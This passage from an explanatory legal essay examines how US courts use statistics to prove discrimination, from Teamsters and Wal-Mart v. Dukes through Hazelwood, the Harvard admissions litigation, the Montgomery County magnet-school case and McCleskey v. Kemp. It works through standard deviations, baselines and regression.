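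The testimony filled a gap in the figures, which did not show how many Black drivers were interested in hauling freight between cities. Not every local driver wanted to. More than a third of the company's white drivers worked locally, and a local driver who transferred went to the bottom of the seniority list, which meant the worst routes and the greatest risk of a layoff. The testimony of men who had asked for the jobs and received evasive answers was good evidence against the possibility that Black drivers were even less interested than white drivers.

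The figures, in turn, made the testimony harder to dismiss. The company had almost no minority line drivers anywhere in its system, so it was difficult to regard the forty incidents of discrimination as exceptions. Without the figures, a few bad managers might have explained forty incidents over the years at a company with thousands of employees.

The justices wrote that statistics can establish a prima facie case in employment, just as they do in jury selection, though "like any other kind of evidence, they may be rebutted". In *Hazelwood*, a teacher-hiring case decided the following month, they confirmed that a gross disparity alone may be enough in a proper case. Statistics can therefore be enough without witnesses, but only if the employer fails to rebut them.

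An employer with a plausible explanation for the statistics may well win. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sued Sears over the small number of women in its commission sales jobs and built the case almost entirely on statistics. Sears answered that women were less interested in selling on commission. The agency called no woman who said that Sears had turned her down because of her sex, and in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the company's victory. A few credible witnesses would have made the company's explanation much harder to believe.

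### Wal-Mart's many managers

The trucking company's figures were evidence of a practice throughout one organization. Combined figures are harder to interpret when thousands of people made the decisions separately, and the Supreme Court divided over this issue in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011).

The plaintiffs in *Dukes v. Wal-Mart Stores* wanted to sue on behalf of every woman who had worked in any of Wal-Mart's American stores since December 26, 1998. The proposed class included about 1.5 million women and, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, covered 3,400 stores in 41 regions. Local managers had wide discretion over pay and promotion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes*, the plaintiffs argued that Wal-Mart had a corporate culture full of sexual stereotypes and a policy of leaving managers free to act on them.

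The appeals court let the case go ahead as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. A class action requires a question common to everyone in the group, and the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these women had no such question. The justices did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated, as the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, stressed at the time.

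Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs were suing over "literally millions of employment decisions at once". Each woman's claim depended on why a manager had passed her over. In a passage quoted in the National Law Review's *US Supreme Court Rejects Gender Discrimination Class Action Against Wal-Mart*, Scalia argued that a trial could not produce one answer for all the women unless some "glue" held the managers' reasons together. If the same supervisor had made the decisions, that supervisor's bias could have been the glue. But the majority thought the evidence established only one company-wide policy, which was to let local managers decide. Scalia described this as "just the opposite of a uniform employment practice", and a common and presumptively reasonable way to run a business (quoted in Blackman, 2011, *Instant Analysis*).

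The majority did not think a national total could show that the managers' decisions had a common reason, because very different patterns can produce the same total. Suppose the delivery company has 100 depots, each with its own manager, and each manager makes 30 close choices a year between a man and a woman. If 40 of the managers choose the man 24 times and the other 60 choose him 15 times, men get 62 percent of the jobs. Men would also get 62 percent if all 100 managers leaned slightly, choosing the man 18 or 19 times each. In the first case, the women considered by the 60 even-handed managers have no claim, while in the second case all the women do. The majority similarly objected that a small number of stores could have produced the disparities in the plaintiffs' regional statistics.

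The example also shows that the majority's approach can miss a small bias shared by every manager, which is visible only in the combined figures. Separate figures for each depot would reveal the 40 managers who chose men 24 times out of 30. They would not reveal 100 managers who each slightly favored men, because even an unbiased manager will choose the man 19 or more times out of 30 in about one year in ten.

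Scalia, in the opinion as quoted by SCOTUSblog, found it "quite unbelievable" that all the managers of so large a company would use their discretion in the same way "without some common direction". The plaintiffs had statements from 120 women, or one for every 12,500 class members, and these concerned only 235 of the stores. In *Teamsters*, the government had roughly one account for every eight workers for whom it sought relief.

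Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought that managers had been given common direction. They did not decide "in a vacuum" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2011). Wal-Mart regularly moved them from store to store to keep its methods uniform, constantly monitored the stores, held frequent meetings to reinforce a shared way of thinking and broadcast its own television channel to every store. The majority gave weight to Wal-Mart's official policy against sex discrimination. The *Common Dreams* article, an opinion piece, argues that such a policy is worthless if managers know they can safely ignore it.

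Ginsburg also argued that the discretion was itself the common practice. Women held 70 percent of the hourly jobs in Wal-Mart's stores but only 33 percent of the management jobs. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Against Wal-Mart Employees Seeking Huge Class Action*, Ginsburg wrote that giving supervisors wide discretion, "uncontrolled by formal standards", has long been known to produce unequal effects in some cases. Managers may have biases they are unaware of, and a company that gives them no criteria lets any such biases affect every decision. The dissenters thought the question of whether that system discriminated had one answer for the whole class.

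The dissent seems to be right about human behavior. People who grew up with the same stereotypes can develop the same biases without anyone directing them, so a shared bias among thousands of managers is plausible. It is less clear that this would prove the company's intent. The plaintiffs argued that Wal-Mart knew how its managers' discretion was affecting women and left it in place, but under *Feeney*, intent requires wanting the harm, not just knowing about it and tolerating it. The dissent's point better supports a claim of disparate impact, which the Court had allowed against discretionary systems in Clara Watson's case. The majority replied that although discretion can give rise to such a claim, this does not mean that every woman in the company has that claim in common.

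The decision restricts private class actions more than pattern cases in general. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission does not need to satisfy the class-action rules when it sues, so the agency can still try to prove a pattern across a whole company. But it would have to show that discrimination was the company's regular practice, and an employer with thousands of independent managers would answer that it had no regular practice at all.

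## How large must a disparity be, and measured against what?

A lopsided total is evidence of bias only if it differs from the baseline, which is the result expected from an unbiased decision-maker. Courts argue about what the baseline should be, and rarely about the simple arithmetic used to compare it with the actual total, because a modest change in the baseline can make a disparity that looked like strong evidence of bias consistent with chance.

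### The arithmetic of chance

Suppose an unbiased decision-maker makes n selections, each with the same probability, p, of going to a member of some group. The expected number from that group is np, and the standard deviation, the typical chance variation around that number, is √(np(1 − p)). For the delivery manager's 300 close calls, p is one half, so the expected number of men is 150 and the standard deviation is √(300 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.7. The manager chose 240 men, which is more than ten standard deviations above the expected number.

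The U.S. Supreme Court used this formula in a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). A grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, had indicted Rodrigo Partida, who argued that the county kept Mexican Americans like him off its grand juries. Texas let a judge appoint a few commissioners, who listed fifteen to twenty people they thought suitable. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population, but only 339 of the 870 people it summoned for grand jury service over eleven years had Spanish surnames.

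With n = 870 and p = 0.791, the expected number is about 688 and the standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The shortfall of 349 people is about 29 standard deviations. The justices put the probability of a shortfall this large arising by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting in *Castaneda*, argued that the comparison should start from the people eligible to serve, not from the whole population, which includes children, noncitizens and people who can't read. In another footnote, the majority tried a narrower baseline of residents aged 25 or over with at least some schooling, 65 percent of whom had Spanish surnames. At that rate, the county should have summoned about 566 people with Spanish surnames, and the actual number was still about 16 standard deviations lower. The majority preferred not to rely on this calculation because nobody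 had tested its assumptions at trial, but the calculation suggests that Burger's objection would not have changed the result.

A more serious problem is that the formula describes a random draw, and the commissioners weren't drawing at random. The federal trial judge suspected that they came from the upper classes and chose their peers, few of whom were Mexican American. Either that habit or ethnic bias could produce a disparity of twenty-nine standard deviations. Partida won five to four, largely because Texas never called the commissioners to explain how they made their lists. The state relied instead on the number of Mexican Americans in local office, and three of the five commissioners in Partida's own case were Mexican American. The majority refused to presume that people never discriminate against their own group.

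### Two baselines for one school district

The choice of baseline did matter three months later, in a suit the federal government had brought against the Hazelwood School District, in the northern suburbs of St. Louis, for discriminating against Black teachers. Its principals hired whomever they considered "most competent", weighing qualities such as poise, voice and appearance. The district hired its first Black teacher in 1969. Title VII began to cover public employers in March 1972, and over the next two school years 15 of the district's 405 new teachers (3.7 percent) were Black.

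In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the trial judge compared the racial makeup of the district's teachers with that of its pupils, about 2 percent of whom were Black, and saw nothing wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a fundamental misconception. The right comparison was with qualified teachers in the area from which the district could recruit, because pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs.

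The two sides disagreed about which area to use for comparison. The government counted the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county, where 15.4 percent of teachers were Black. Hazelwood wanted to leave out the city, because the city's schools were trying to keep their teaching staff half Black and so, it argued, drew Black teachers away from the suburbs. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 percent. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, noted that some other districts in the county had faculties that were 10 percent Black, which gives a third possible baseline.

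| Black share of available teachers | Expected Black hires out of 405 | Standard deviation | Shortfall of the actual 15 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% (city and county) | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 standard deviations |
| 10% (some neighboring districts) | 41 | 6.0 | 4.2 standard deviations |
| 5.7% (county without the city) | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 standard deviations |

The Court sent the case back for the trial court to choose a baseline. The trial court was to consider, among other things, how far the city's policy had actually diverted teachers and whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in Hazelwood. Stevens thought this unnecessary because about a third of the teachers Hazelwood had recently hired lived in the city when hired, which he took as sufficient proof that the city belonged in the market. His argument is persuasive, and the table strengthens it. The shortfall passes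 two standard deviations once the Black share of available teachers reaches about 6.1 percent, so Hazelwood could stay below that threshold only with a baseline very close to its own preferred figure.

The choice of which teachers to count also mattered. Measured against the same 5.7 percent, the number of Black teachers on the district's whole staff was more than five standard deviations too low in each year. But the staff included teachers whom Hazelwood had hired before Title VII applied to it, and the government had to prove discrimination after the law took effect for the district.

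Figures on who had applied might have avoided the argument about geography, and the justices said they would be very relevant, but neither side had reliable ones. The Court had recognized in *Teamsters* that such figures can mislead, because people who know that an employer turns their group away may not bother to apply. Hazelwood had done most of its recruiting at white colleges, so a small number of Black applicants would not have cleared the district of discrimination.

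### What "two or three standard deviations" means

In *Castaneda*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that, in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. *Hazelwood* repeated the remark. Many lower courts have since treated two standard deviations as a threshold, although the justices did not present it as one and added in *Hazelwood* that precise calculations are not necessary. The range between two and three is also wide. A fair process would produce a gap of at least two standard deviations, in either direction, about once in 22 times, and a gap of at least three about once in 370 times.

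Those probabilities are p-values, the probability that a fair process would produce a disparity at least as large as the one observed. One of Stevens's law clerks calculated the p-value for Hazelwood's preferred baseline and got about 5 percent, the usual cutoff in social science. The clerk seems to have counted only shortfalls of Black teachers. Counting equally large surpluses as well roughly doubles the figure, so the same hires can pass or fail the test depending on which statistical convention the analyst chooses.

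The chance that an employer discriminated depends on the other evidence and on how common discrimination was to begin with, so a p-value of 5 percent does not mean a 95 percent chance of discrimination. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employers discriminate so heavily that a test with a 5 percent threshold always catches them. The test will also flag about 5 percent of the 950 fair employers, or about 48. Nearly half of the employers it flags did not discriminate. A civil court has to decide whether discrimination is more likely than not, and it cannot do that from a p-value alone.

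A result below the threshold doesn't prove that an employer was fair, either. Stevens pointed out that even by Hazelwood's own baseline, the district had hired 15 Black teachers when the expected number was 23. In his view that gap, whatever its weight, still tended to show discrimination, so it could not help the district rebut the rest of the government's case. Justice William Brennan, who voted with the majority, agreed with him on this.

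The result depends on the number of decisions as well as the size of the gap. If the percentage disparity stays the same, the gap between the actual and expected counts grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. A manager who chooses men for 6 of 10 positions is about 0.6 standard deviations above an even split. Choosing men for 60 of 100 positions is 2 standard deviations above, and 600 of 1,000 is more than 6. If Hazelwood had kept hiring at the same rate for two more years, its shortfall on the 5.7 percent baseline would have risen from 1.7 to almost 2.5 standard deviations.

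Very large samples create the opposite problem. Someone who chooses men 5,100 times out of 10,000 is also two standard deviations above an even split, though few people would consider a 51 percent share seriously unfair. A court therefore needs to know how large a disparity is as well as how unlikely it is. The simplest measure is absolute disparity, the difference in percentage points, which was 40 in *Castaneda*. But if a group makes up 5 percent of a county, excluding all of its members produces a gap of only 5 points. *Representative Cross Section* (2026), a law review note about jury pools, warns that courts can miss underrepresentation in such places if they rely only on absolute disparity, and recommends also using comparative disparity and standard deviations. Comparative disparity divides the gap by the group's expected share, which gives 51 percent in *Castaneda* and 100 percent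 in the county that excludes the whole group. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in disparate impact cases, also uses a ratio.

Repeated testing can make fair decisions look biased. If the delivery company has 20 depots with unbiased managers and an investigator tests each one at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant disparity. Reporting only that depot would present a chance result as evidence of bias. One remedy is to raise the threshold for each test, which for 20 tests means requiring roughly three standard deviations instead of two.

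The same thing happens when a litigant chooses the period after seeing the figures. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner asked the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to concentrate on the grand jury of 1977. He had reasonable grounds, since that grand jury had indicted him and 1977 was the only year in which all three jury commissioners had served together. The judges refused because *Castaneda* requires proof of underrepresentation "over a significant period of time". The refusal seems right, because almost any year would have had something special about it, but it makes a short burst of discrimination harder to prove.

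### Adjusting for lawful differences

The binomial formula treats candidates as interchangeable. Employees differ in education, experience and much else, and analysts usually handle this with regression, a method for estimating how much each factor contributes to a result when the others stay the same. A simple model of pay might be:

salary = a + b × (years of education) + c × (years of service) + d × (1 if the employee is Black, 0 if not) + an error term

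The coefficient d is the average difference in pay between Black and white employees with equal education and service. If d is minus $400, Black employees earn on average $400 less than white employees with the same education and service.

Leaving a factor out of the regression biases the estimated pay gap only if that factor both affects pay and differs on average between the groups. Suppose that the delivery company pays drivers $200 for each year of earlier driving experience, and that its male drivers have on average two more years than its female drivers. A regression that omits experience will show women earning $400 less, even if the company ignores sex completely. The error equals the omitted factor's effect on pay multiplied by the average difference between the groups, which here is $200 times two years.

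Employers can always name another factor that a regression left out, so courts have to decide how complete a regression must be. The Supreme Court addressed this question in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). North Carolina's agricultural extension service, which advises farmers, had kept a separate branch for its Black staff until 1965 and had paid them less. The pay gap continued after the two branches merged. A regression that controlled for education, years of service and job title put the gap at $331 a year in 1974 and $395 in 1975. The appeals court refused to accept the regression as evidence because it did not include every measurable factor that might affect pay, such as differences in county contributions to salaries.

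The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A missing variable normally affects a regression's weight as evidence, not its admissibility, although some regressions are too incomplete to be useful. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove discrimination with scientific certainty. The justices also criticized the extension service for declaring that many factors go into a salary without trying to show that accounting for them would eliminate the gap. It is fair to expect this of an employer, which usually holds the data needed to test its own explanation.

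Some explanations, such as a lack of interest in a job, are much harder to measure than a county's contribution to a salary. Sears defended itself against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission by arguing that women lacked interest in commission sales. Women were 61 percent of the applicants for full-time sales jobs but only 27 percent of those hired to sell on commission. The commission jobs involved expensive goods such as furnaces and tires, and paid better. The agency's statistician adjusted for six characteristics, including age, education and sales experience, but assumed that male and female applicants for sales work were equally interested in selling on commission.

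The trial judge thought that this assumption ruined the analysis. Sears managers testified that they had tried to persuade women to take the jobs and that many women disliked the risk and the competition. Two historians of women's work also testified. Rosalind Rosenberg, for Sears, said that women had long had different goals and preferences at work from men. Alice Kessler-Harris, for the agency, answered that women had taken such jobs whenever employers opened them, so their apparent preferences often reflected which jobs were open to them. The judge found Sears's evidence more convincing.

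When the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld that decision in *EEOC v. Sears* (1988), Judge Richard Cudahy dissented in part. He thought his colleagues had accepted stereotypes about women as evidence of what women wanted, and he pointed out that the company's test for sales applicants had asked whether they had a low-pitched voice or had played on a football team. An employer that advertises a job as one for men can expect fewer women to want it. A difference in interest can lawfully explain a disparity, but it is weak evidence of the employer's innocence when the employer helped to create that difference.

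### When the control carries the bias

Adding more factors to a regression doesn't always make it more accurate. Suppose the delivery manager gives every applicant a score for reliability, marks women down, and then hires strictly by score. A regression that includes the score will show no effect of sex, because a man and a woman with the same score have the same chance of being hired, while a regression that leaves it out will show a large effect. Both regressions would give the same results as before if the manager's scores were honest and the men really were more reliable. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the score is a qualification or part of the discrimination before interpreting either result.

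Two economists disagreed about such a score in a lawsuit against Harvard. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued the university in 2014, claiming among other things that it deliberately held down the number of Asian Americans it admitted. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University analyzed six years of applications for the group, and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed the same records for Harvard.

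Harvard's staff gave applicants academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal ratings. The personal rating covered qualities such as kindness, courage and integrity, which staff judged from essays, recommendations and interviews. About 21 percent of white applicants received one of the two best personal ratings, compared with about 18 percent of Asian Americans, whose academic ratings were higher on average.

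Arcidiacono left the personal rating out of his main model because he believed race influenced it. Asian Americans got lower personal ratings than the rest of their files would predict. He also excluded recruited athletes, the children of alumni and staff, and applicants on a special list kept by the dean, groups that Harvard admitted at far higher rates. He found a substantial penalty against Asian Americans. In one of his illustrations, an Asian American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had a 35 percent chance if he had been white.

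Card included the personal rating and the special applicants, added details such as parents' occupations, and analyzed each year separately. The effect of being Asian American was then close to zero and not statistically significant. He argued that the rating contained information about applicants that appeared nowhere else in the data, so leaving it out would make differences in essays and recommendations look like effects of race. Students for Fair Admissions replied that alumni interviewers, who had met the applicants, gave Asian Americans personal ratings comparable to those of white applicants.

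Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019 after a three-week trial. She found it statistically reasonable to include the rating or leave it out, and she accepted that without it the model showed a small but significant disadvantage. She thought most of the gap in ratings probably came from differences in the material Harvard received, including recommendations from teachers who might have been biased. She could not rule out some unconscious bias among the admissions staff. But the group had not identified any applicant whom Harvard had demonstrably rejected for being Asian American, and she found no intent to discriminate. An appeals court agreed in 2020. The Supreme Court struck down Harvard's open use of racial preferences in 2023 without settling which economist was right about the rating.

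More regressions on the same files could not have settled whether the rating was biased. Better evidence would have come from outside the rating system, for example from having readers rate the same essays and recommendations with names and other signs of ethnicity removed. Without such a test, the result depended on the burden of proof, which was on the challengers.

### Magnet schools and the previous policy as a baseline

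In the Harvard case, both economists agreed to compare applicants with one another. A dispute over four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, is about whether to compare a group's results with those of other applicants or with its own results under an earlier policy.

According to the court opinions reprinted in the Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026), Asian American children were 14.8 percent of the county's students in 2013–14 but held nearly half the places in these "magnet" programs. Some members of the school board wanted the programs to look more like the county. Starting in 2017, the district considered all fifth graders, not just those whose parents applied, and it later compared their test scores with those of children at schools with similar levels of poverty. During the pandemic it dropped its in-person entrance exam and introduced a lottery.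 To enter, a child needs good grades and a score at or above the 85th percentile among children at schools with similar levels of poverty.

The Association for Education Fairness, a group of mostly Asian American parents, says the purpose was to reduce the number of Asian Americans. Many of the parents' children attend schools with little poverty. The association calculates in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that children at the wealthiest schools needed a math score at the districtwide 93rd percentile to enter the science lottery, while children at the poorest needed only the 60th. The trial court's figures for Asian American children support either side, depending on the comparison.

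| School | Share of children considered, 2021–22 | Share admitted under the previous policy, 2020–21 | Share admitted under the lottery, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 16.5% | 44.4% | 29.3% |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | 16.5% | 24.3% | 32.0% |
| Takoma Park | 13.2% | 35.4% | 20.8% |
| Eastern | 13.2% | 23.9% | 22.3% |

Asian American children won more than their share of places at all four schools under the lottery, but the share they won fell from the year before at three of the four. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes a one-year fall at two schools and an increase at the other two, but the trial court's table also shows a fall at Eastern. Some of the fall may have an innocent cause, because the Asian American share of the children considered was also lower than the year before, by about five percentage points for Clemente and King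 and three for the others.

The trial judge dismissed the case in 2022 because Asian Americans made up a larger share of the students admitted than of the pool. She also found no facts suggesting that the district had chosen the lottery to discriminate. By the time of the appeal, the Fourth Circuit had decided a similar case, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), about Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. A new admissions policy there had cut the Asian American share of offers from 73 percent to 54 percent. The judges upheld it, in part because Asian Americans were about 49 percent of the applicants. That precedent bound the judges in the Montgomery County appeal, who affirmed the dismissal in February 2026.

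At an early stage of the Virginia case, Judge Toby Heytens gave the main argument for comparing offers with applicants. He said that using the old policy as the baseline would create "a floor against which all future policies will be judged" (quoted in the Association for Education Fairness appendix). A school whose entrance exam happened to exclude most Black children could then hardly replace that exam, because any fairer one would reduce some other group's share.

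Justice Samuel Alito made the opposing argument when the Supreme Court declined to hear the Virginia case in 2024. He wrote that the applicant-pool test lets officials discriminate against any group "with impunity" as long as that group still does better than others. Suppose a group makes up 15 percent of applicants and earns 45 percent of the places on merit, and officials then rewrite the rules in order to cut its share to 20 percent. Under the applicant-pool test, the group has not been harmed, because its share of places is still larger than its share of applicants.

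*Hazelwood* helps the school board less than its brief suggests. The board cites it in support of using the applicant pool, but the justices there insisted on a pool of qualified teachers and warned that the general population is a poor baseline for jobs that need special skills. Montgomery County considers every fifth grader, so its "applicant pool" is the general population of that age. Limiting the pool to children who qualify for the lottery wouldn't solve the problem, because the parents say the qualifying scores are the means of discrimination. That baseline would then have the same defect as a tainted personal rating.

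Courts disagree more deeply about whether a plaintiff who can prove intent needs to prove harm to a group at all. In a challenge to Boston's selective schools, a trial judge found that three of the seven committee members harbored some racial animus, but the families who sued lost because the group had not fallen below its benchmark. In 2024, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, instead allowed a challenge to New York City's selective high schools to continue even though the number of Asian Americans admitted had risen in some years. It reasoned that a racially motivated policy is still unlawful if it fails to achieve its aim. In a Philadelphia case in 2026, the Third Circuit held that harm to the group as a whole is only one way to prove a discriminatory effect.

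The Montgomery County Board of Education replies, correctly, that all these courts require some discriminatory effect as well as intent. But the Second and Third Circuits would accept proof of harm to particular children who lost places because of the racial purpose, however well other children in their group did. This approach fits better with the rule that Title VII and the Constitution protect individuals, but it needs yet another baseline, the policy officials would have chosen without any racial aim. In Montgomery County, that policy might not have been the old exam, which the district could not safely hold during the pandemic.

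The Supreme Court agreed on October 19, 2026, to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), but the docket for the case shows that the justices narrowed the question. The parents had asked whether they must show any disparate impact before a court considers intent. The justices will decide only whether challengers to a neutral admissions policy must show that their group as a whole suffered relative to its share of the applicant pool. They could answer no and still leave lower courts to decide what other harm, if any, a plaintiff must prove. The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the board's on January 19, 2027. The Court has not set a date for argument, but ABC News, in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), expects it in the coming months.

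## Does a proven pattern show that any one decision was biased?

Suppose 100 qualified women apply to the delivery company in a year when an unbiased manager would have hired 40 of them, and the manager hires 20. The shortfall is about four standard deviations, and the company has no lawful explanation for it, so a court finds a pattern of discrimination. But of the 80 women the manager rejected, 60 would have been rejected anyway, and only 20 lost a job because of bias. If nothing distinguishes the 80 from one another, the probability that bias caused any given rejection is 25 percent.

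The calculation divides the extra rejections by all the rejections: (80 − 60) / 80. The result exceeds one half only if bias has more than doubled the rejection rate, which is often impossible when jobs are scarce. If the manager had hired no women, the rate would have risen from 60 to 100 percent, and each woman's chance of having lost a job to bias would still be only 40 percent. A company can therefore reject every woman who applies, and none of them could show from the numbers alone that she would probably have been hired.

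These percentages concern but-for causation. If the manager took three points off every woman's score, sex was a motivating factor in all 80 rejections, although it changed the outcome in only 20. We can't tell from the total whether he did that or singled out a few women and treated the rest fairly.

### Presuming that everyone was a victim

At the remedial stage of *Teamsters*, the trial court had to decide which workers should get line-driver jobs and back-dated seniority. The government sought relief for more than 400 workers but had specific evidence of discrimination against only about 40. The trucking company and the union argued that each of the others should get nothing until the government proved that he was an actual victim.

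The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, following its decision a year earlier in *Franks v. Bowman Transportation Co.* Once the government has proved a pattern, it need only show that a worker applied for the job and didn't get it. The court then presumes that he was a victim, and the company must prove that it turned him down for a lawful reason, whereas in an ordinary individual case it would only have to offer evidence of one. The government may still argue that the company's reason is a pretext.

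The justices defended the presumption in a footnote. They reasoned that a proven pattern makes it more likely that any single decision was part of it, and that the company is a proven wrongdoer that has the records and knows why it rejected each person. The point about likelihood is true but weak, because a pattern can make bias in a given decision more likely and still leave the probability at only 25 percent. The presumption mainly rests on the view that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of error when its own conduct has made the truth hard to recover.

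Under the presumption, how much relief the delivery company owes depends on its records. If it can prove which 60 women would have lost to stronger candidates, it owes relief only to the other 20, but if it can't prove this for any of them, it may owe relief to all 80, four times the number it harmed. Employers therefore have a good reason to keep records, but in close calls even an honest employer may be unable to reconstruct who would have won.

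People who never applied can be victims too. The justices reasoned that a "Whites Only" sign on a hiring-office door would deter far more people than the few who ignored it. But a worker who didn't apply must first prove that he would have applied without the discrimination. The government argued that a worker's willingness to take a line-driver job now was enough proof. The justices disagreed. The appeals court's order offered the jobs with seniority dating back to when each man first qualified, but anyone who transferred earlier would have started at the bottom of the seniority list. Accepting the better offer was therefore weak evidence that he would have taken the worse one. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought it was stronger evidence than that and would have left the question to trial judges.

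### Sharing out the loss

If a court presumes that every worker was a victim, it can count more victims than there were jobs. The justices recognized that several workers might have been denied the same vacancy. They told the trial court to weigh each worker's situation when it allocated the limited places, and accepted that the result would be imprecise.

A court could instead calculate the total loss and divide it equally. If each of the 20 jobs at the delivery company was worth $40,000 in lost pay, the company would owe $800,000, or $10,000 to each of the 80 women. The company would pay for exactly the harm it did, but 60 women would receive money for jobs they would never have had, and the 20 real victims would get a quarter of what they lost.

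Some courts have done this with small groups. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), a trial judge awarded full back pay to each firefighter in a group that had competed for two promotions. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that they should instead share the value of two promotions. In *Doll v. Brown* (1996), Judge Richard Posner recommended a similar calculation for single plaintiffs, in which someone who lost a 25 percent chance of promotion would recover 25 percent of the promotion's value.

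The Supreme Court has been less receptive to averages in large cases. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Ninth Circuit had approved a plan to try a sample of the women's claims and apply the average result to the rest. All nine justices rejected this "Trial by Formula". Title VII bars back pay for anyone the employer turned down for a lawful reason, and Wal-Mart was entitled to prove such reasons one employee at a time. The Court's objection is convincing when an employer can still prove its reasons. When nobody can reconstruct the decisions, the court has to divide the loss, pay everyone in full, or pay nobody. Dividing the loss seems the least unfair.

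### Warren McCleskey's sentence

Warren McCleskey, a Black man, took part in the armed robbery of a furniture store in Fulton County, Georgia, in 1978. Someone shot and killed a white police officer who answered a silent alarm. The evidence pointed to McCleskey, and a jury convicted him of murder and sentenced him to death. He asked the federal courts to set the sentence aside, arguing that Georgia's use of the death penalty was racially biased.

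McCleskey's main evidence was a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Defendants charged with killing white people received death sentences in 11 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for those charged with killing Black people. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in his case, *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), gives the figures for each combination of the defendant's and victim's race.

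| Defendant and victim | Prosecutors sought the death penalty | Defendants sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |

The murders might have differed in other ways, so Baldus collected data on 230 factors that could explain the gap. In a regression that controlled for 39 nonracial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court wrote that such defendants were 4.3 times "as likely" to receive one, which is a larger claim. The defendant's race mattered much less, with a ratio of 1.1.

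Baldus testified that race mattered most in the middle range of cases, where prosecutors and jurors had a real choice, and made no difference in the most brutal cases, where almost any jury would choose death. In the middle range, which included McCleskey's case, 34 percent of defendants with white victims received death sentences, compared with 14 percent of those with Black victims.

The arithmetic gives McCleskey a much stronger case than the women at the delivery company. If an unbiased system would produce the 14 percent rate, then 20 of every 34 death sentences in comparable white-victim cases, or 59 percent, resulted from the victim's race. On these figures, the victim's race was more likely than not the reason someone in McCleskey's position was sentenced to death. Bias can more than double the rate of death sentences because they are rare, but it usually can't do so for rejections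 because they are already so common.

He lost by five votes to four. The trial judge had criticized the study, partly because data were missing and even its largest model failed to account for about half the variation in sentences. The majority assumed that the study was valid, so the justices disagreed about what a valid study could prove.

Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. McCleskey had offered no evidence specific to his case. His own expert had testified that the statistical models described averages and could not show whether race explained a particular sentence.

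The U.S. Supreme Court had accepted statistics as proof of intent in jury selection and employment, so Powell had to distinguish those cases. An employer or a jury commission makes many decisions over time, so it is fair to attribute an unexplained pattern in those decisions to that body. The Georgia figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each of which decided only one case. A jury may also consider anything about the defendant's life and crime, whereas an employer judges applicants on roughly the same qualifications. An employer can respond to the statistics, but jurors can't testify about their reasons, and Powell thought that prosecutors should not have to defend old decisions because of a study of what scores of other prosecutors did.

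Powell added that a lawful explanation was already apparent, because McCleskey had committed a crime for which Georgia law allowed the death penalty. Since criminal justice depends on discretion, Powell demanded "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that someone had abused it. McCleskey's argument against the state legislature also failed because he had not shown, as *Feeney* required, that it kept the death penalty because of its racial effects.

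Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, focused on prosecutors' decisions to seek the death penalty, where the racial gap was especially large. He would have applied the framework of *Castaneda*, the grand jury case, and required the state to explain the gap with neutral criteria. He also denied that a valid conviction defeats a claim of discrimination, because the Court had often overturned convictions of people who might well have been guilty when officials had kept Black citizens off their juries.

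Powell's argument is strong for the jurors, who had no record of earlier decisions and no connection with the other juries. It is weaker for the prosecutors, since a district attorney's office decides case after case, much as an employer does. A year earlier, in *Batson v. Kentucky*, the Court had held that when the circumstances suggested bias, prosecutors had to explain why they removed Black jurors. Powell's point about the numbers is stronger, because Fulton County alone had far fewer cases than the whole state. His point about the lawful explanation is the least convincing. McCleskey's crime made him eligible for the death penalty, but prosecutors and juries spared many other defendants who were also eligible. Like the warm references in the delivery manager's files, this reason is true of the person it describes but doesn't explain the choice between that person and another.

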